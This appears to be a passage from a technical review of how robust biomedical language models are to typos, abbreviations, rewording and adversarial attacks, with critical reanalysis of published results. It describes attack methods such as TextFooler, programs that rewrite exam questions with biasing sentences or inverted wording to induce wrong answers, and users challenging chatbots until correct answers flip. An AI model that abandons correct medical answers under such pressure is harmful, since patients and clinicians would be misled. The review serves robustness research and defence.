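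### Adversarial pre-training on medical text

The PubMedBERT team, including four people who had also worked on ALUM, tried adversarial pre-training on PubMed abstracts. The next table compares their results with ALUM's. Each cell gives clean F1 after ordinary pre-training, followed by clean F1 after adversarial pre-training.

| Dataset | Names to find | BERT, trained on Wikipedia | PubMedBERT, trained on PubMed |
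|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | Diseases | 84.6 → 86.9 | 87.8 → 88.0 |
| BC2GM | Genes | 79.7 → 81.1 | 84.5 → 84.1 |
| JNLPBA | Proteins, cells and similar | 75.7 → 76.5 | 79.1 → 79.2 |

The gains almost disappear with medical pre-training. Ordinary PubMedBERT also scores higher than ALUM on every dataset, though the two teams fine-tuned their models differently. For example, plain BERT scored 85.7 on NCBI-Disease in tests by Gu and colleagues, but 84.6 in those by Liu and colleagues.

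Gu and colleagues found that adversarial pre-training lowered the average score on their 13-dataset benchmark from 81.16 to 80.77, which they call a slight degradation. The average gives equal weight to six types of task, and question answering accounts for the whole decline. Its two datasets fell from 55.8 to 53.3 and from 87.6 to 82.7, while the average of the other five types rose by about 0.3 points. That rise comes mostly from BIOSSES, a set of sentence pairs, where the correlation went from 92.3 to 94.1. Gu and colleagues list BIOSSES and both question answering datasets among the small datasets on which results vary between random seeds. Without these three, the average changes by about −0.1 points, so the result is better described as "no clear effect" than as "slight degradation".

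Gu and colleagues suggest that adversarial pre-training helps most when the pre-training text is varied and differs from the text of the final task, which for biomedical tasks is true of Wikipedia but not PubMed. The explanation fits both columns of the table, but they didn't test it, for example by adding general text to PubMed. They also reported no robustness results, so adversarial pre-training could have made PubMedBERT more robust without changing its clean scores.

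### Adversarial fine-tuning in RanAT4BIE

*RanAT4BIE* uses adversarial training only when fine-tuning a standard PubMedBERT. It compares PGD, FreeLB, FGM and SMART. FGM takes a single gradient step, as Miyato and colleagues did, and SMART penalises changes in output, as ALUM does. Averaged over the four methods, clean F1 rose on all six datasets. The gains ranged from 0.2 points for diseases in BC5CDR to 1.6 points for CHEMPROT, a dataset of chemical-protein relations.

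The paper's own contribution is to skip the adversarial part for a random half of the training batches, which left the gains about the same. It reports a saving in computation of up to 50%, but the saving only approaches 50% as the number of gradient steps grows. If ordinary training takes 3 units of computation per batch and each gradient step adds 3 more, training with three steps takes 12 units. Skipping the adversarial part for half the batches lowers the average to 7.5, a saving of 37.5%.

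Even the gains on clean data are uncertain. On all six datasets, the scores for ordinary PubMedBERT match Gu and colleagues' published scores to the second decimal place, so they were probably copied rather than rerun. If so, some of the improvement could come from different fine-tuning settings. The CHEMPROT scores also differ between the paper's two tables, with FreeLB at 81.1 in one and 79.3 in the other.

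*RanAT4BIE* concludes that its method improves robustness but does not test it on altered text. It reports only micro-averaged F1 on the original test sets, which is not enough to calculate a relative drop.

### Whether small vector changes protect against changed words

An adversary who changes word vectors can move them in ways that no rewording could produce, but only by a distance of up to ε. In *FreeLB*, Zhu and colleagues argue that this adversary is "strictly stronger" than one who changes text, which is true of the direction of the change but not of its size. Replacing "acute" with "severe" moves a vector by the whole distance between the two words, and training doesn't cover the replacement if that distance is greater than ε. In ALUM's pre-training, each number in a vector may change by at most 0.00001, so a vector of 768 numbers moves by less than 0.0003, far too little to reach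 another word.

Misspellings are harder for this training to cover. BERT may split "warafrin" into more fragments than "warfarin", and small changes to the existing vectors can't add another. The training can therefore protect against typos only indirectly, by making the model's output less sensitive to input changes in general.

The size limit matters in practice. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to sort news items by topic and then attacked it with TextFooler, which could change up to 30% of the words. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy under attack was 19.1%. The table shows the results as they loosened the size limit.

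| Limit ε | After-attack accuracy, PGD | After-attack accuracy, FreeLB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 30.5% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 45.8% |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 95% throughout. A limit of 1 has the same effect as no limit, because the number and size of the steps already restrict how far δ can go. Li and colleagues then removed the limit and gave FreeLB 30 steps, which raised after-attack accuracy to 51.5%. With more steps it fell, possibly because the changed vectors no longer resembled the original text.

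Retraining on altered text gave an after-attack accuracy of 38.6% on the same news items. On longer film reviews, it gave 19.0%, compared with 45.3% for FreeLB without the limit. So training on vectors can protect against changed words, at least when the changes to the vectors are large. But the advantage depends on the attack. Against BERT-Attack, removing the limit lowered FreeLB's after-attack accuracy on news from 43.9% to 41.8%.

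With standard settings, the protection is modest. The next table shows Wang and colleagues' 2025 results for BERT under the TextFooler attack, on film reviews (SST-2) and inference between everyday sentences (SICK). The last row is their own method.

| Fine-tuning | SST-2: clean → after attack | Relative drop | SICK: clean → after attack | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% → 6.3% | 93% | 86.9% → 20.8% | 76% |
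| PGD | 91.2% → 12.6% | 86% | 86.2% → 37.2% | 57% |
| FreeLB | 92.2% → 10.8% | 88% | 88.8% → 28.1% | 68% |
| Component removal and pooling | 90.9% → 30.4% | 67% | 84.3% → 38.7% | 54% |

On SST-2, PGD doubles the after-attack accuracy, but the model still misclassifies seven in eight attacked sentences. PGD does much better on SICK, which is closer to clinical inference. With five gradient steps, training took 3.3 times as long under PGD and 2.6 times as long under FreeLB.

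### Removing the principal component

Wang and colleagues' method changes the model's vectors without any adversarial search. For each text, the last layer of BERT gives one vector per piece, which together form a matrix X with one row per piece. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the direction v₁ that accounts for the largest share of these vectors. The program then removes that direction from every row:

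X ← X − (X v₁) v₁ᵀ

If v₁ were (1, 0), a vector of (5, 2) would become (0, 2). The model fine-tunes with this operation built in, so it learns to classify texts from what remains. Wang and colleagues argue that very common words tend to line up with the dominant direction, which gives attackers a predictable weakness. Removing that direction spreads the vectors more evenly but also discards some useful information, which would explain the small loss of clean accuracy.

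On SST-2, the removal alone gave an after-attack accuracy of only 10.3%, slightly below FreeLB, while the full method gave 30.4%. The full method adds a parameter-free attention step that combines the pieces' vectors into one sentence vector. This step alone gave 16.1%.

Randomness may also account for part of the result. Wang and colleagues use a fast approximate decomposition that involves random numbers, and when they replaced it with the exact one, after-attack accuracy fell from 30.4% to 24.5%. They speculate that unpredictable results make it harder to construct an attack. But random variation in the model's confidence could also disrupt TextFooler's search without making the model's answers more reliable.

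The method adds only about 20% to training time, but it worked less well on Qwen2.5, a generative model. It raised that model's after-attack accuracy on SST-2 from 5.7% to 9.1%, or to 13.2% with the top three directions removed.

*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains with Llama 3, another generative model. On a fact-checking dataset, accuracy under a mix of word and character attacks was 24.5% without a defence, 67.3% with FreeLB and 76.3% with component removal. Clean accuracy also rose, from 51.8% to 81.7% with component removal. Component removal discards information, so it is unlikely to add 30 points by itself, and something else in the training probably differed.

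FreeLB's results also varied widely between datasets. On CSQA, a set of commonsense questions, accuracy after attack was 22.1% with FreeLB and 48.0% for the undefended model. The 48.0% figure is doubtful, because Abouzaid and colleagues also report that the undefended model got 63.1% of attacked questions wrong, which would leave 36.9% right, still more than with FreeLB. They conclude that protection against changes to word vectors carries over inconsistently to changes in the words themselves.

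### What has been tested on biomedical text

The biomedical results for ALUM, PubMedBERT and *RanAT4BIE* are all scores on clean text. They suggest that adversarial fine-tuning may improve accuracy by a point or so and that adversarial pre-training on PubMed brings no clear gain. The attack results for PGD, FreeLB and component removal in the studies above come from news, reviews and other non-medical text. The biomedical evidence is stronger for retraining on altered text, because Moradi and Samwald and others measured its effect on altered biomedical test sets.

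Abouzaid and colleagues' results on technical questions give some indication of how FreeLB might perform in a specialised field that was absent from fine-tuning. On climate science, FreeLB raised after-attack accuracy from 27.0% to 34.2%. On aerospace engineering, it raised clean accuracy from 49.0% to 62.5% but left after-attack accuracy at about 45%, so the relative drop grew from 8% to 27%. The aerospace set has only 80 questions, but the result illustrates how a method can improve clean accuracy without making a model more robust.

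A direct biomedical test would need little new work. *RanAT4BIE* fine-tuned PubMedBERT on BC5CDR with four adversarial methods, and Araujo and colleagues had already made versions of the BC5CDR test set with typos and synonyms. Running the *RanAT4BIE* models on these altered sets, along with a PubMedBERT fine-tuned with the same settings but without adversarial training, would give the missing relative drops.

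## Relative drop in generative medical models

Generative models such as GPT-4o write their answers instead of choosing a label. Users can phrase a medical question in almost any way, so the wording is another possible source of errors. Relative drops in accuracy range from zero, when a question contains a few typos, to more than 90%, when an attack program is allowed to rewrite the question.

### Prompts, repeated runs and graders

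A prompt usually combines an instruction, patient details and a question. Researchers can alter any of these or add something, such as a false claim or a follow-up message that disputes the model's answer. *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, a 2026 benchmark built on invented acute-care cases, lists changes in wording, order, tone, urgency and intended audience that may shift a recommendation while the clinical facts stay the same.

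Answers can also differ between two runs of the same prompt because the software usually picks each piece of text at random, according to probabilities the model gives to the possible next pieces. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the software always picks the most likely piece.

This randomness can look like a lack of robustness. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly in 90% of runs. Two runs on the same text will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. An attack program with five tries will get at least one wrong answer 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time, even if it never changes the text.

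Researchers therefore set the temperature to zero or take the majority answer over several runs. But a majority vote changes the relative drop. If each run is right with probability p, the majority of three runs is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. When an alteration lowers p from 95% to 85%, the relative drop is 10.5% for single runs and 5.4% for the majority vote. Most people ask a chatbot once, so the single-run figure is closer to their experience.

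Open-ended answers also need a grader, and a poor one can make accuracy seem to drop when it hasn't. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted the names that chatbots used for lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant sold as Vyvanse. Among answers that mentioned the drug, 8% of those to clinicians and 33% of those to patients used only the brand name. A program that searched only for the generic name would miss many more correct answers to patients, so accuracy would seem to drop when a clinician's question was reworded as a patient's.

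Language models can also grade answers. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to check whether open answers met physicians' criteria. Its judgments matched physicians' in 189 of 197 cases.

### Typos, missing words and lay wording

Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT on identifying the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by disease and answering questions about patient notes. BlueBERT did only the first two tasks. They added typos, replaced words with similar-sounding ones ("deed" for "did"), or removed up to half of the words, each at three levels.

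Of the 270 reported results, 56% improved or fell by less than 5% of the original score. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 for the same answers each count as one result, so there were fewer than 270 separate tests. A second count has 72 entries, which matches one score for each combination of model, task, alteration and level. The columns show the change relative to the original score.

| Alteration | Rose | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5–50% | Fell by more than 50% |
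|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Similar-sounding words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Removed words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Removing words reduced accuracy the most, but it often removes information needed for the answer. In one example, a question about "scleral icterus" (yellowing of the eyes) loses the word "icterus", so a doctor couldn't answer it reliably either.

Some of the gains are also doubtful. For example, the model labelled an abstract about gallbladder cancer as "neoplasm", meaning tumour, while the dataset's label was "digestive system disease". When an alteration affected key terms such as "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the dataset's label. The new answer counted as correct, although the original was medically reasonable and the dataset's label was questionable.

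On the two classification tasks, BlueBERT's scores changed by less than 5% in 44 of 72 results, compared with 36 for GPT and 34 for Llama. A newer type of model therefore isn't automatically more stable than a fine-tuned encoder. These results don't show that encoders are more robust in general, because BlueBERT had thousands of training examples for each task and the generative models had five examples in the prompt.

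*BioPulse-QA* (Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues, 2026) tested four generative models on questions about recent drug labels, clinical trials and guidelines, then reworded the questions or added minor typos. The table gives relative drops in F1, which here measures the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. A negative value is an improvement. Typos in questions about drug labels did not change any scores.

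| Model | Reworded: drug labels | Reworded: trials | Reworded: guidelines | Typos: trials | Typos: guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.4% | 0% | −2.6% | −2.2% | 0% |
| o1 | 9.3% | −11.9% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.1% | −16.3% | −23.1% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.6% | 14.0% | 8.3% | 10.5% | 6.0% |

Bhattarai and colleagues conclude that models cope better with typos than with rewording. The typo results are fairly clear, and only the smallest model lost much. The rewording results are harder to interpret because Gemini's large gains may have come from clearer questions, or from answers that happened to share more words with the reference answer. They acknowledge that F1 penalises correct answers that are worded differently from the reference.

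The public-health study by Zhao and Yang also included a milder test than the false claims described earlier. They replaced medical terms in each question with everyday ones from a consumer health vocabulary. Each cell gives accuracy over 300 questions, with the relative drop in brackets.

| Model | Original | False claim added | Lay wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.7% | 67.3% (3.3%) | 68.0% (2.4%) |
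| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 45.3% (21.4%) | 55.0% (4.6%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0% | 54.0% (10.0%) | 58.7% (2.2%) |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 66.0% | 58.0% (12.1%) | 66.0% (0%) |

On average, false claims lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and lay wording lowered it by 1.4. Zhao and Yang write that the confidence intervals with and without the false claim don't overlap, but in their table this is true only for Mistral. A paired test might still find real differences for the other models. Lay wording did cause some errors. For example, in a question about a patient with lupus and a blood clot, replacing the names of the blood tests with lay terms led two models to a wrong answer, apparently because they could no longer match the question to the options.

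### Rewriting the question to cause errors

Pan and colleagues ran a much harsher test on 16 models from 2024 and 2025. They began with MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where the models' median accuracy was 86%. Changing the instruction from "only one option is correct" to "more than one option can be correct" lowered the median to 80%.

For each model, they then took 100 questions that it had answered correctly. An attack program had up to five rounds to produce a wrong answer, using six kinds of alteration:

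- It replaces the correct option with a statement that no option is correct.
- It inverts the question, for example by asking which drug is *not* the best choice.
- It adds more wrong options that look plausible.
- It changes a measurement to an impossible value, such as a body temperature of 48 °C, and adds an option saying that the text contains false information.
- It adds an irrelevant story, such as a relative's illness.
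- It adds sentences that favour a wrong answer, for example by saying that colleagues prefer it.

The median failure rate was 94%, and the lowest was 69%, for OpenAI's o4-mini. The program altered only questions that the model had answered correctly, so the failure rate is an attack success rate and equals the relative drop in accuracy. A model that started at 80% accuracy and failed on 94% of those questions would end at about 5%.

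This figure isn't comparable with the drops for typos and synonyms, because several of the alterations change the correct answer. Inverting the question was the most effective alteration, with an average failure rate of 60% on its own. The model has to select all the remaining options when the question is inverted, and missing one counts as a failure. This tests whether a model can solve a new and harder question rather than whether it can tolerate a change in wording.

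Allowing five rounds also raises the success rate. If the rounds were independent, a 43% success rate in each would be enough to reach 94% overall. Most models failed within three rounds, so the success rate per round was probably higher.

The irrelevant stories and biasing sentences leave the correct answer unchanged, so separate results for them would be closer to an ordinary relative drop. However, the paper describes biasing sentences as highly effective on MedQA in its results section but ineffective there in its discussion.

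Pan and colleagues also tested the six best models on 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physicians' grading criteria. The program picked one criterion that the model's answer had met, such as advising emergency care, and rewrote the prompt once to try to make the model miss it, which worked in 76% of cases on average. For each kind of alteration, two physicians judged at least 92% of the rewritten prompts valid. Any change to a prompt can alter the details of a long answer, so a control with neutral rewording would help show how many criteria the models miss without an attack.

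A user can sometimes change a model's answer just by questioning it. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, researchers challenged four chatbots' answers to 237 exam questions over three rounds. The paper reports how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and the original accuracy in the table is calculated from these counts.

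| Model | Original accuracy | After three challenges | Relative drop | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 86.5% | 72.6% | 16.1% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81.0% | 72.2% | 10.9% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 60.3% | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| Sider Fusion | 59.9% | 59.1% | 1.4% | 19.0% |

Sider Fusion lost about as large a share of its correct answers as the other models did, but its relative drop makes it look almost immune. It had many more wrong answers to correct, and the 25 it corrected nearly cancelled out the 27 correct answers it lost.

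### Triage advice

Low starting accuracy also affects the results in *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark asks whether a patient can manage at home, whether they need to see a clinician, and whether they need a test or referral. The correct answer to each question is the majority vote of three physicians on the original case. Each of five models answered every question three times, and its majority answer counted.

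GPT-4o rewrote the cases in four ways. It swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the patient's language more colourful, or made the patient sound less certain. The tone changes were slight. In one example, the only difference is the word "really", added to a sentence saying that a patient's arms sometimes hurt after a sneeze.

The table averages the results for the two changes of gender. The last column shows how much of its balanced accuracy above 50% each model lost. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. The relative drops and the last column are calculated from the paper's tables.

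| Rater | Original accuracy | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Loss above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | 2.2 points | 2.5% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 3.4 points | 3.7% | 22% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | 2.2 points | 2.5% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | 10.4 points | 11.6% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | 15.0 points | 19.2% | 82% |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | 3.3 points | 4.4% | 21% |

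MedGemma, Google's medical model, scored 74% on these tasks, well below the roughly 84% to 86% that always choosing the more common answer would have scored. Its absolute drop was fairly small, but Gourabathina and colleagues warn that its stability "comes from a low starting point". After correction for chance, it lost about as much as GPT-4o. Llama-3.3 matched the physicians on relative drop but lost more than twice as much as they did after correction for chance, because much of its accuracy came from favouring the common answer.

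The physicians' drop is probably overestimated, because their votes on the original cases helped define the correct answers, which raised their original accuracy.

Changes of tone did more harm to some models. When cases were rewritten in colourful language, GPT-4o lost 10.1 points and Qwen 15.9, while MedGemma lost at most 3.6 points under any rewrite. To check that the rewrites hadn't changed the medical facts, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. In these cases, averaged over all four rewrites, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points, Qwen 13.0 and DeepSeek 14.2, while the physicians gained 0.8.

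### Drug names

Most drugs have a generic name and at least one brand name, and swapping them should never change the answer to a question. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) swapped the names in MedQA and in MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical exams, using pairs that physicians had annotated. Performance fell by 1% to 10%. They suspect that the models had seen many of the test questions during training. If so, inflated original scores explain part of the drop, and the models may know less about the drugs than those scores suggest.

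Another possible reason is that generic names contain clues to a drug's class. The names of many drugs that slow the heart end in "-olol", for example, so a model can guess metoprolol's class from its ending but not from its brand name, Lopressor. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 model showed little sign of specific knowledge for 51–59% of the drugs tested, and seemed to rely on such parts of the name for another 12–18%.

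*TxAgent* (2025) went further and replaced drug names with descriptions of what the drugs do. A model had to name the drug and then answer a question about it. Llama-3.1-70B named 23.6% of the drugs, compared with 55.8% for GPT-4o and 60.1% for TxAgent, a system that can look up drug information. Llama got both steps right in 20.1% of cases, so it answered correctly about 85% of the time when it identified the drug. Most of its errors came from failing to identify the drug, which is a gap in knowledge more than a sensitivity to wording.

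### Newer, larger and medically tuned models

Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of both model size and medical training in *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*. They replaced one wrong option in an exam question with the name of another drug or disease, leaving the question and the correct option unchanged. The table shows attack success rates on MedQA when the replacement was chosen to favour names close in meaning to the correct answer.

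| Model | Type | Original accuracy, drug questions | Success rate, drugs | Success rate, diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl, 3B | General | 31.8% | 13.5% | 16.1% |
| Flan-T5-xxl, 11B | General | 32.3% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Flan-UL2, 20B | General | 38.2% | 12.3% | 15.7% |
| GPT-3.5, 175B | General | 43.8% | 11.2% | 11.5% |
| MedAlpaca, 7B | Medical | 47.9% | 8.2% | 12.5% |
| JSL-MedLlama-3, 8B | Medical | 82.7% | 10.2% | 18.5% |
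| Llama2-Medtuned, 13B | Medical | 37.1% | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Palmyra-Med, 20B | Medical | 38.2% | 13.3% | 21.5% |

The largest general model had the smallest relative drop in its group, while the two largest medical models had the biggest drops in theirs. The four medical models came from different developers and base models, though, so size may not be the reason. Random guessing among four options scores 25%, so many of the weaker models' correct answers were probably lucky. JSL-MedLlama-3's results are more informative because its original accuracy was by far the highest. It still lost a tenth of its correct answers on drugs and almost a fifth on diseases. Some replacements were also unfair. If the correct answer is "diabetes II", a model that chooses the new option "diabetes" isn't clearly wrong.

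The results in Alkaeed's *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) can't show whether BioBERT or GPT-3.5 is more accurate or more robust. The paper describes accuracy falling from 98–99% to 94–95% after changes in wording, but these figures match its "response rate", which it defines as the share of valid responses, not correct ones. Alkaeed also used BioBERT without fine-tuning, so it had no trained output layer for choosing an answer.

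Larger models seem to handle typos better. In tests by Bhattarai and colleagues, only the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost more than 3% under typos. Size and overall ability give less protection against attacks. Pan and colleagues found average failure rates of 87% for proprietary models and 98% for open ones on MedQA, but no significant difference between the six best models on HealthBench. Simple changes also affect newer models. Replacing words with synonyms in the clinical questions used by Kostić and colleagues caused a relative drop of 5% for GPT-5-Nano and 1% for the much larger Qwen3-235B. None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026, whose drops could be considerably smaller.

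There is little evidence that medical tuning makes generative models more robust. The medical models that Xian and colleagues tested were about as easy to mislead as the general ones. The closest comparison is between MedGemma and Gemma 3, the general model it is based on. Both models' scores fell by more than 35% when Pan and colleagues merely told them that more than one option could be correct.

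## Why robustness matters for clinical text

Clinical notes naturally contain misspellings, abbreviations and local wording. A model that fails on altered test texts may therefore fail on real notes, although the tests often contain more changes than a real note would.

### How notes vary

The rate of misspelling depends on who is writing and under what conditions. Workman, Shao and colleagues (2019), in *An efficient prototype method to identify and correct misspellings in clinical text*, cite earlier studies in which misspellings made up 5% of some clinical text and more than 17% of the text on one subject. They searched 50,000 surgical pathology reports and 26,786 emergency department notes from the US Veterans Health Administration for misspellings of the 1,000 most common words. The emergency notes contained 211 different misspellings, including "sucidal" for "suicidal", over four times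 the 48 found in about twice as many pathology reports. These counts don't give an error rate because they don't include how often each misspelling occurs.

In both collections, about half of the misspelled versions had a letter missing. Swapped letters and wrong letters, the two kinds of typo that Araujo and colleagues tested, made up only 21% of the versions in the pathology reports and 32% in the emergency notes. Their program also misspelled every medical term it found. In their published example, it misspelled six of the twelve words, far more than the 5% that Workman and colleagues cite.

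Drug names may be misspelled more often than average. *Combining string and phonetic similarity matching to identify misspelt names of drugs* (2019) cites a rate of up to one misspelled generic name per six entries in electronic drug information systems. It also links such errors to as many as 12% of adverse drug events, but that figure seems to include illegible prescriptions and confusion between similar names.

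Abbreviations are more common than misspellings. Frings, Rust and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosis decoded*, examined the diagnosis sections of 436 discharge summaries from 112 German hospitals and clinics. Abbreviations made up 14.5% of the words. Of the 1,156 different abbreviations, only 151 occurred more than five times, and two physicians judged that about half of those were understandable only in context. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* (2025) found 350 different abbreviations in 200 Australian discharge letters, and about half of the abbreviations occurred only once. A model is unlikely to learn an abbreviation that rarely appears in its training text.

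The same disease can also have many names. In the German summaries, 87 entries for diabetes mellitus used nine versions of the name, including "DM", "Diab. mell. II" and the misspelled "Diabetes Melitas".

Layout and detail vary between hospitals and specialties. The German diagnosis sections ranged from 2 to 745 words. Larger hospitals wrote about 22 words per current diagnosis and small ones about 13. Standard diagnosis codes appeared in 92% of the sections from psychiatry but only 14% overall, and rehabilitation clinics, which have to follow a set report form, also included them more often than other institutions. Abbreviations were rarer in small hospitals, at 8.2% of words, than in medium-sized ones, at 12.4%. (Frings and colleagues must have calculated these two shares differently from the overall 14.5%, which is higher than the figure for any type of hospital.)

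Dictation adds another kind of error. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) compared 217 notes from two US health systems with the original recordings. The software made 7.4 errors per 100 words. It turned "Rapamune", a drug that prevents transplant rejection, into "Verapamil", a heart drug, and "inadequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia" into "adequate evaluation". Such errors are correctly spelled but change the meaning, so a model can read the note correctly and still be wrong about the patient. The robustness tests in earlier sections don't cover them, because those tests assume that the altered text still has the same correct answer.

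### What ordinary variation does to models

*Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (Moradi, Blagec and Samwald, 2021), an early test of ordinary noise, applied 16 kinds of change to four datasets. Some were typing errors, while others replaced a phrase with its abbreviation, repeated a word or changed the tense of a verb. A program made the changes without querying any model.

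They tested three models pre-trained on clinical notes. The table shows the relative accuracy drops for one of them, Bio-ClinicalBERT, which they call ClinicalBERT. "Characters" covers misspellings and capitalisation changes, and "words" covers the other changes.

| Task | Original score | Characters, one change | Characters, up to four | Words, one change | Words, up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
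| Finding key parts of trial abstracts | 73.6 | 8.3% | 16.3% | 9.9% | 16.4% |
| Relations in patient reports | 73.2 | 6.2% | 13.7% | 7.7% | 14.5% |
| Inference (MedNLI) | 82.4 | 7.7% | 14.8% | 7.5% | 13.6% |
| Sentence similarity | 83.7 | 9.7% | 15.6% | 10.2% | 16.0% |

The first change did about as much harm as the next three combined. On MedNLI, common misspellings from a Wikipedia list lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, more than any of the random typing errors. Replacing a phrase with its abbreviation lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, although hospital notes are full of abbreviations. In one example from the similarity task, "shortness of breath" became "SOB" and "chest pain" became "CP", and ClinicalBERT rated the similarity of two nearly equivalent sentences 3 out of 5 instead of 4.5.

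Moradi and colleagues also asked ten people with medical training to judge 50 altered samples. For milder changes, such as typos and abbreviations, a majority of the judges found the meaning unchanged in 87% of the samples. For deleted words, negation, changed word order and synonyms, they found it unchanged in only 30%, and 40% of the samples no longer made sense. The researchers had expected this, so for those four kinds of change they checked each test text by hand, corrected its label where necessary and discarded the meaningless ones. Invalid test items therefore probably don't fully explain the accuracy drops.

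These models are now old, but a more recent study, *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, found that ordinary variation also affects an encoder from 2023. MedDeID is software that finds names, dates and other identifying details in Dutch notes so that hospitals can remove or replace them before using the notes for research. Its developers fine-tuned two copies of the same encoder, one on 4,470 real notes from Antwerp University Hospital and the other on 6,493 artificial notes with deliberately varied formats.

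The main score is recall, the share of identifying characters that the model finds. On 300 other notes from the same hospital, the hospital-trained model reached 98.9% and the other model 96.1%. On 100 notes from a general practice, the hospital-trained model reached 87.0% and the other 90.3%. The developers' explanation is that a model trained on one hospital's notes also learns that hospital's conventions. All the other systems they tested also did worse on the general-practice notes, so these notes may be harder, but that wouldn't explain why the two models changed places.

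The developers then changed one feature of the notes at a time. The table shows the change in recall in percentage points, and an asterisk marks statistically significant losses.

| Change | Test notes | Hospital-trained model | Model trained on artificial notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of patients' names | Artificial | −19.2* | 0.0 |
| Format of patients' names | Hospital | −2.5 | +14.5 |
| Format of caregivers' names | Hospital | −6.8* | +2.9 |
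| Dates moved to other years | Hospital | −4.8* | −4.0* |
| Dates moved to other years | General practice | −7.8* | −4.1* |
| Format of dates | Hospital | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| Format of dates | General practice | +0.6 | −1.0* |

The format of names greatly affected performance in some tests, and the hospital-trained model did worst on initials. Changing the format of dates had little effect, but the hospital-trained model found fewer dates the further back in time they were moved, possibly because its training notes covered a limited range of years. If so, a model could become less reliable simply because time passes.

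The individual figures are imprecise because the loss of 19.2 points is based on 91 names in artificial notes, and the gain of 14.5 points on only 40 names. Replacing names with different ones caused no significant loss for either model, so neither seems to depend on previous exposure to particular names.

### From drops to errors

A relative accuracy drop is hard to relate to a hospital's workload until someone converts it into a number of errors. BioBERT's accuracy on MedNLI fell from 85.6% to 64.0%, a relative drop of 25%, when Moradi and Samwald attacked it with misspellings generated by HotFlip. At those rates, a model that reads 10,000 notes would make 1,440 errors on the original text and 3,600 on the altered text, two and a half times as many.

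The ratio of errors after the change to errors before it is

(1 − A_attack) / (1 − A_clean) = 1 + D × A_clean / (1 − A_clean)

where D is the relative drop. The last factor is the number of right answers for each wrong one. It is about 6 for a model with 85.6% accuracy and 99 for one with 99%, so the same relative drop multiplies the errors of an accurate model far more.

| Case | Before | After | Relative drop | Errors per 10,000 | Ratio |
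|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT on MedNLI, HotFlip misspellings | 85.6% | 64.0% | 25.2% | 1,440 → 3,600 | 2.5 |
| ClinicalBERT on MedNLI, one changed word or letter | 82.4% | 76.0% | 7.7% | 1,765 → 2,396 | 1.4 |
| MedDeID, from hospital to general practice | 98.9% | 87.0% | 12.0% | 110 → 1,300 | 11.8 |
| Invented example | 99.0% | 97.0% | 2.0% | 100 → 300 | 3.0 |

(For MedDeID, the errors are missed characters, and the model is the one trained on hospital notes.)

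The figure of 3,600 for BioBERT assumes that someone attacks every note. If a share s of N notes is altered, the number of extra errors is

N × s × (A_clean − A_attack)

With one note in twenty altered, BioBERT would make 108 extra errors on 10,000 notes, not 2,160.

A similar calculation gives a rough estimate of the harm from ordinary typos. If 1% of words are misspelled, a 20-word sentence has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of containing at least one misspelling. ClinicalBERT lost 6.3 points of accuracy from one character-level change, so it would make about 115 extra errors on 10,000 such sentences. If 5% of words are misspelled, the chance rises to 64% and the extra errors to about 400, or somewhat more because some sentences would contain several typos. An attack on every sentence could cause many more errors, but these would occur without an attacker.

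### What an average hides

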